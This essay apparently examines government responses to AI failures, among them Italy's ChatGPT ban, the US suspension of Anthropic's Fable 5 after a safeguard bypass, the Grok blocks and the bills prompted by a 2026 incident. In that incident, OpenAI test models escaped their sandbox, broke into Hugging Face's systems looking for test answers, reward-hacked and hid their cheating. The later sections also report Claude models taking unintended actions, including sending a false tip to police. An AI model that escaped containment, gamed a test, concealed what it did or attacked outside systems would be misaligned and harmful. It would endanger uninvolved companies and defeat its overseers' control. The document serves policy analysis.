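*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of responses to AI failures. It covers 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. A language model listed the responses described in each article and sorted them into types. It found at least one response in 6,902 articles, and the final classification includes 6,893 of those articles.

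Restrictions, such as switching off a feature or withdrawing a system from a country, appear in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Companies imposed most of these restrictions themselves. Legal or regulatory action appears in 33.5% to 44.6% of entries, but that includes lawsuits and prosecutions. Investigations, fines, orders and other actions by regulators and governments appear in 26.6% of classified entries in the largest database (1,209 of 4,548) and 20.6% in another (251 of 1,218). Both shares fall to about 17% when articles that reported no response are included.

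Even that figure doesn't measure how often governments ban AI systems, because it counts an investigation that leads nowhere the same as an order to shut down. Legal responses are also overrepresented, because the press reports lawsuits but usually not an engineer's quiet repair. The study did not measure whether any response worked. The few cases in which a government cut off an AI system are better evidence on that question, but they are the famous ones and may not be typical.

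### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency order dated 30 March. The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked the service there.

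The breach prompted the order, but the regulator's main legal complaints would have applied even without a breach. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set the conditions for the service's return. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data. OpenAI could meet the other requirements after the service returned.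 It had until 15 May to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web, and until 31 May to submit a plan for checking ages. By 30 September it had to have checks in place to keep out children under 13, and older minors who lacked parental consent.

None of these conditions concerned the security fault. The incident prompted the regulator to act on wider problems, much as the dog attacks of 1991 prompted ministers to act on a proposal they had already heard. Unlike the ministers, the Garante told OpenAI exactly what to change. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the regulator announced the order, and OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe.

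The suspension obtained changes within a month, but the formal penalty failed after three years. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* records. The court held that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, and did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing.

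### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost Italian programmers

Economists could measure how the Italian ban affected programmers' output because programmers leave a public, timestamped record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The best-known result, which is also the least reliable, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper reported in April 2023 that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. It measured output by software releases, which are rare. On a given day about 2.4% of the developers in the relevant group published one, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall.

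The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. However, Italian users' chance of closing an "issue" (a bug report or request attached to a project) on a given day fell by about a third.

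In the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, newer users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This may be because ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were often wrong in 2023 and beginners were slow to notice, or because ChatGPT distracted them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the effect shrank within days.

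*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and reached a result less favourable to the regulator. It compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT cut Italians' coding activity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what the shorter study found.

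The two studies probably disagree largely because they cover different lengths of time. A programmer can finish work already in hand during the first week and fall behind later. The longer study covers the whole ban, so it is the better guide to the ban's effect. A 6.4% loss over four weeks is a little more than one working day in twenty. This figure comes from public, open-source projects, which may not represent programming in general. ChatGPT was also far less capable then than today's models.

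Some Italians tried to get round the block. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52.2 points on Google's 100-point scale. The average rise over the week was 20.6 points. Searches don't show how many people used a VPN, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Use of its "bridges", entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9.4%, but ordinary Tor use barely changed. Bonabi and colleagues also saw VPN searches rise and then fall back, and concluded that evasion was unlikely to have altered their results much.

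### How the United States switched off two models for everyone

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days. It was built on Mythos, with safeguards to stop the public from using that model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past those safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The government has not published the letter, but an official confirmed that the department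 sent it, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reached people inside the country because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

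The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that no company running a cloud service could have obeyed the order more narrowly. Export controls work on things that inspectors can count and visit. People sign up for a chatbot with an email address, a VPN can disguise their location, and nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. The order was therefore both too broad and too easy to get around. British police have similar but less severe trouble with the XL Bully, because they can examine the dog.

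### Whether the bypass justified the order

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. According to that account, as relayed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the controls a last resort.

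Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It said the bypass was narrow, revealed a few known, minor software flaws, and worked on other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, Anthropic also said that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for faults of this size, no leading company could release one.

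Anthropic showed the underlying research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known cybersecurity expert, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity". Broadly, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do security work that it refused when they asked for it directly. The work was finding flaws in code, repairing them and testing the repair, which people who defend computer systems do every day. A safeguard strict enough to block this work would also block those defenders. Moussouris had read the research, unlike most people commenting on it, but Anthropic had chosen her to see it. A group of security experts also wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order.

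The critics' case contains some tension. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, attackers lost little when Fable 5 disappeared, and so did defenders who could switch to GPT-5.5. The critics can reply that switching is harder for a company with a model built into its systems than for a criminal with a laptop. That is plausible, but it means the harm to defenders came from disruption and was probably smaller than the harm of losing a unique tool.

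The government had a better argument than its published explanation suggests. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so only Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using those abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

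Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could use to decide whether to restrict a model: whether it lets an adversary do something that existing models don't, or simply whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test, under which restrictions would be rare. The second could cover almost every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. Officials never said which test they were using. One news report, based on a single source, said they also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

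Politics makes the government's motive harder to judge. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences. Some observers concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

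Nobody outside the negotiations can settle the technical dispute without the letter and the government's evidence, but the process is easier to judge. American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA. The government overrode those reviews within about a day, based on one company's private report and with no published finding.

### Eighteen days and the terms of return

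On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, the first users to get a model back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the talks had made "significant progress". Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were on the list. So the model with fewer safeguards returned first, to known users, while the public still had no access to the more restricted one.

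The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic said it would let federal agencies test its frontier models before release and assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, with an agreed response. In June, nobody had an accepted way to tell a minor bypass from an emergency, which such a scale would provide.

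RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the restored Fable 5 would now redirect some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Defenders who wanted the newer model for those tasks may therefore still be unable to use it for some of them.

The government's legal power to do this again is uncertain. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad types a question, and the United States has not traditionally treated the use of American online software as an export. Rozenshtein pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short. He still considered the government's case plausible,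 partly because the rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. In late July, Rasser still described the law as unsettled. He wants Congress to replace such orders with a review agency and graded remedies.

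The R Street Institute fears that the order will set a precedent that any later administration could use against any company. Although the restriction lasted less than three weeks, the threat of another could influence AI companies for years.

### Whether customers left

Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. Rasser warned that each sudden shutdown pushes customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. CEPA also wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground, and that allied governments had learned how easily Washington could cut them off. These claims are reasonable, but neither Rasser nor CEPA gives usage figures.

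If a large cloud provider or a service that routes requests to many models published such figures, they would be quite easy to interpret. Daily use of each model before, during and after the 18 days would show how many customers moved to Opus 4.8, to GPT-5.5 or to a Chinese model, and how many came back. The number who came back matters most, because a company that switches models for two weeks loses some time, but one that rewrites its software around a rival may never return. Without these figures, the claim that the shutdown helped China is a guess about how many companies switched to Chinese models permanently.

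The effect on safety is just as uncertain. If an attacker loses one model and moves to an equally capable one, the ban does not prevent the attack. Moving customers to Chinese models could even increase misuse if those models have weaker safeguards than Fable 5, as CEPA says many do. But most customers were never going to attack anyone, so the effect depends on how many of the few dangerous users switched, which usage data would not show.

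### Bans on particular uses and particular users

Governments have sometimes tried to stop one use of an AI system without removing the whole system. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Anyone could see the images on X, so there was no dispute about the cause like the one over Fable 5.

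Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. The blocks were blunt because they also stopped harmless uses, such as writing an email. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics called charging for the abuse, and then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures. Both countries had restored access by early February, after X gave assurances about safeguards.

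Britain targeted the use of AI to make fake nudes. In December 2025, before the worst of the scandal, the government promised to outlaw "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In January ministers said they would also bring into force a law, already passed by Parliament, that makes it an offence to create intimate images of someone without consent. Both measures had been proposed before the incident, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

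A ban on nudification tools affects almost no legitimate users, because the tools have hardly any other purpose. But a law that covers only software made for undressing people in images misses general image editors that will do the same thing on request, as Grok did. Making it an offence to create such images covers any tool, but the police then have to find the person who made them.

Chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners have led to limits on a group of users. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers such chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Popchanovska and colleagues record that the company responded by hiring heads of trust and safety and of content policy. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had at times discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. OpenAI said it was working on stronger protections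 for teenagers and easier access to emergency help. The study did not check whether the companies did what they announced.

Character.AI went much further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A milder California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using such chatbots.

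A few deaths could justify an age limit even if most conversations are harmless, provided children lose little by being kept out. But some lonely teenagers may lose a source of comfort, and others may give a false age or take the same conversation to a general-purpose chatbot that handles it no better. To choose between a warning and a ban, a legislator needs to know how often chatbots make a suicidal teenager worse or better. The lawsuits can't show this, because they can only establish what happened to two boys.

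### Why the AI bans were short

| Case | Trigger | Who lost access | How long | Where users went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data breach | Everyone in Italy | 4 weeks | Some looked for VPNs; use of Tor bridges rose about 9% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Disputed safeguard bypass | Everyone, worldwide | 18 days, or 14 for some Mythos 5 users | Unknown |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Everyone in both countries | About 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |
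| Character.AI's open-ended chat, from 2025 | Suicides and lawsuits | Users under 18 | No end date | Unknown |

All three government shutdowns suspended a named company's product rather than banning a whole category. That probably explains why they ended in weeks, while the pit bull ban has lasted 35 years. OpenAI, Anthropic and X each had a strong reason to negotiate and could change the product quickly, whereas pit bull owners can't change their dogs to satisfy the government.

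The three shutdowns also differ in how well they addressed their causes. X changed the function that people had abused. The Garante secured changes that were defensible on their merits but had little to do with the breach. The American order was the least connected to its cause, because it sorted people by nationality when the alleged fault lay in the safeguards, and an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

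Limits on children's use are more likely to last. They apply to a whole group of users, and companies lose fewer customers by accepting them than they would in a general shutdown. Lifting them would also be politically risky, as it is with dog bans.

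## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the laws proposed after it

Members of Congress introduced two bills within two days of learning whose models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and a proposal for a permanent ban followed six weeks later. No government switched off an AI system because of the breach.

### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and ran the tests in an environment that should have had no internet access. Some of the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July,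 also took part.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. The company's staff detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before they knew whose models were behind it. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made its own disclosure on 21 July.

The models obtained a limited amount of private data, and no injuries were reported. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still treats the breach as a milestone, calling it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

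### Two explanations and what they mean for the law

One explanation is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI's investigation supports this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. The models rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried riskier methods instead. Most already had the correct answer, but they expected the test to check their method as well. It didn't, so attacking Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

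The other explanation is that OpenAI contained its models badly. In Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, the security researcher Jake Williams said he strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab. OpenAI's later account supported his suspicion. In late May, one of its teams saw a model reach the internet without permission. In early July, the models' activity caused an outage, and engineers fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the tests. The managers who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to spot the activity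 in real time.

If the models' behaviour is the main problem, they are dangerous wherever anyone runs them, and other companies may be training models that behave the same way. That is an argument for testing how models behave, for powers to shut them down and, if nobody can fix the behaviour, for limits on building them. If containment is the main problem, the breach is more like a leak from a badly run chemical plant, and inspections, security standards, incident reports and liability could deal with it, as Klonick recommends.

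Both explanations can be true, because the breach required an attempt to get out and a barrier that failed. Suppose that a model tries to escape in a share *a* of test runs, and that the barrier fails against a share *c* of those attempts. Over *n* independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *ac*)ⁿ.

If *a* is one in 10,000, *c* is one in 100 and the company does a million runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. Making either attempts or barrier failures ten times rarer would cut it to about 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a law could usefully address either the attempts or the barrier. OpenAI's runs were not independent, however, because its models shared what they had found. One escape made others easier, so catching the first one early mattered more than it would have if the runs had been independent.

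By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

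These reports make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, especially as one came from a government body that specialises in AI safety. They don't show that escapes were becoming more common, because after a scandal, other organisations search their records and disclose what they find. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many test runs had no escape.

### Why state reporting laws probably did not apply

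OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach voluntarily. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that no current policy on frontier-model risks would have required anyone to alert the public or even the government. Covino and colleagues think the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and they note that federal law does not require companies to report incidents involving internal models.

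California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach met neither condition.

A developer in California must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* says that OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating, so a lawyer could argue that this clause covered the breach. But the lawyer would also have to show the materially greater risk, which is much harder.

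Covino and colleagues say that even when an incident qualifies, these laws require little more than a summary. The larger problem is that they mostly apply only after serious harm. The breach was a useful warning because it revealed a dangerous weakness while doing little harm, and a threshold based on deaths will miss most warnings of that kind.

### The proposals in order

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Warner said the incident showed why government agencies should be involved throughout testing. But a pre-release testing rule would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned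 to release. Toner calls companies' internal use of such models an "enormous blind spot" in current policy.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, formally introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems. It covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

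Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding an ability from its monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The bill sets no expiry date for such an order, and an appeal to the department would not suspend it. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that AI-safety groups praised the bill.

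The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to the breach its sponsors cited, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models were inside another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that this was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

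The revenue rule may also leave a gap for new models. They have no sales from the previous year, so on a literal reading the bill might not cover them until the year after their release. The department could correct this when it makes the annual updates to the definitions that the bill requires. The sponsors may not have had a breach like this one in mind, since the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

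Six House members, three from each party, introduced an audit bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It grew out of a draft that two of them released on 4 June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under the bill, a frontier-model developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

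The FRONTIER Act fits the breach much better because it covers models that companies use internally. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. OpenAI disclosed the breach within about 72 hours of its 19 July alert, so the rule would have changed little at that point. But if an unauthorised connection to the internet counts as a loss of control, OpenAI would also have had to report the first one in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill does not define "loss of control", however, so a company could decide that a brief connection did not qualify.

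The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Officials could not use any other legal power to restrict a model on those grounds, which would make another improvised shutdown like June's harder to justify. In return, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

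Just after OpenAI's disclosure, Greg Casar called for independent testing, compulsory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, as Kahn and Forlini reported. By 3 September he and Bernie Sanders were proposing a much broader measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

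On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Like the FRONTIER Act, the accord calls for audits, but no law makes companies comply with it.

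On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings about the technology. A victory could halt development without a vote in Congress, although the court would be applying a law written for other purposes.

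| Proposal | What it would restrict | Would it have covered the breach? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's testing plan | Release of the most powerful models before testing | Not the unreleased model | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A company's system, after a serious incident | Doubtful, because it excludes structured testing | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, through audits, reports and temporary orders | Probably, if the models used enough computing | In committee |
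| White House accord | Six companies, by their own agreement | Auditors might have found the weak containment | In effect, but voluntary |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Further development by five companies | Yes, by stopping the work | Filed 12 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI for a time | Yes, by pausing the work | Not enacted |

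Congress has passed none of these bills. Lieu hopes to pass his before the new Congress meets in January, when he will join the leadership of a Democratic House. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may soften its limits on the states. On 19 November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but according to Broadband Breakfast no revised text had followed.

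### How closely this resembles 1991

Lawmakers used proposals that already existed, as British lawmakers had with the Dangerous Dogs Act. Terry Lewis had tabled his motion against pit bulls four days before the attack on Rucksana Khan. Warner's plan, the proposal on which the FRONTIER Act was based and the draft Kill Switch Act all came before OpenAI's disclosure. It is understandable that lawmakers reused proposals to act quickly, but this helps explain why a bill that its sponsors promoted as an answer to the breach might not cover it.

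The results have been very different so far. The Dangerous Dogs Act became law 68 days after the attack on Khan. Congress had enacted nothing by 27 September, 68 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The White House accord came two days later but was not a law. By early December, more than four months had passed since the disclosure.

Kenneth Baker's government controlled the Commons timetable and could pass a bill in one sitting. American bills must pass committees, two chambers and usually the president, and Sanders and Casar are not in the party that controls the present Congress. AI companies also have far more money and influence than pit bull owners had. No child was injured this time, so an incident in which models killed people would be a better test of whether American politicians would rush into a ban.

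Most of the early proposals were also narrower than the dog law. Baker promised a ban within four days of the attack on Khan, but Casar first asked for tests and disclosure and proposed a ban six weeks later. Panic in the first few days does not easily explain a ban proposed that late. Casar may have learned more about the danger, or concluded that milder measures would not pass or would not work.

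### Defining AI by what it can do

Any ban on a category of AI needs a definition that officials can apply. The magnet rule used the flux index, but lawmakers have not found an equivalent for AI. The danger is closely tied to a model's abilities, which are difficult to measure. The amount of computing that went into the model is easier to measure but only loosely related to the danger.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. The first, as worded in the summary, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of work, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is much broader than the description in Sanders's announcement, "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which would exclude systems that only match people.

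AI models already on sale may meet the first definition. They translate, write software and solve mathematical problems better than most adults, but are less reliable than the best specialists on long or unfamiliar jobs. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, how many kinds of task count as a broad range, or how reliably the system has to perform. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term commonly means a system about as capable as people across most mental work, and under that meaning the proposed ban could have made Astra illegal from its first day.

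Sanders and Casar probably don't intend their permanent ban on superintelligence to cover the most advanced current models. If it did, it would already cover much of what their proposed pause on advanced AI is supposed to cover, and having both wouldn't make sense.

The phrase about easy modification lowers the threshold further. A company can make a model more capable by giving it better tools. It can also reduce the model's safeguards to reveal abilities it normally refuses to use, as OpenAI did for its test. Including such changes is sensible because a criminal could make them too, but a regulator then could not judge a model only by the version customers see.

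The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and no product on sale obviously meets it. Proving that a system meets it would be difficult, because nobody can safely run the full test. Officials would have to rely on signs such as whether a model evades shutdown or breaks into systems without permission. OpenAI's models did some of this in July, but most people would not say they could have overthrown a government. A workable law would need to specify how many of these signs are enough and who decides.

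According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition. The accord signed that day therefore uses almost the same word as Sanders's bill for a far larger category.

### Defining AI by computing power

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a computer), including those used in any later fine-tuning. This compute threshold avoids disputes about intelligence. It also has an important advantage over a test of abilities, because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

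But the threshold may already be too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would fall below the bill's threshold, though some of them had advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but it would have to report incidents only for models above the threshold.

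The gap will probably grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they cut the amount needed by two thirds each year, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations now will require about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to take account of more efficient methods but only allows it to raise the threshold, so lowering it would take another Act of Congress.

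A threshold in dollars has a similar flaw. As computing becomes cheaper, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million buys more operations, so the law would apply only to larger models, even as smaller ones became more capable. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice as many if the price halves. The word "developed" could help, because officials might count the cost of experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. The department could also revise the definition in either direction, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow.

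The FRONTIER Act's separate tests of company spending and revenue are more robust. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended them in a statement as a way to spare small innovators unnecessary paperwork. A company that spends $10 billion on AI development is likely to have dangerous models even if each one takes less computing than before. If Congress kept the spending tests and dropped the count of operations, the law would cover all of that company's general-purpose models, but it would still miss a small laboratory that built something dangerous cheaply.

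### Defining AI by how people use it

A law can also define the forbidden category by what people do with a model. Toner compares AI companies to laboratories that handle deadly germs, where the required protection depends on how dangerous the material is. A similar rule for AI could forbid companies to test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned down unless an independent inspector had approved how the test was isolated. That rule would have applied to OpenAI's July tests regardless of how much computing power the models had used, but would not affect someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter.

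A narrow rule about hacking tests would have missed the first signs of trouble. OpenAI's models first reached the internet without permission in May, during training, before the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. A broader rule could require secure isolation for any advanced model in training, but it would cover most of what AI companies do.

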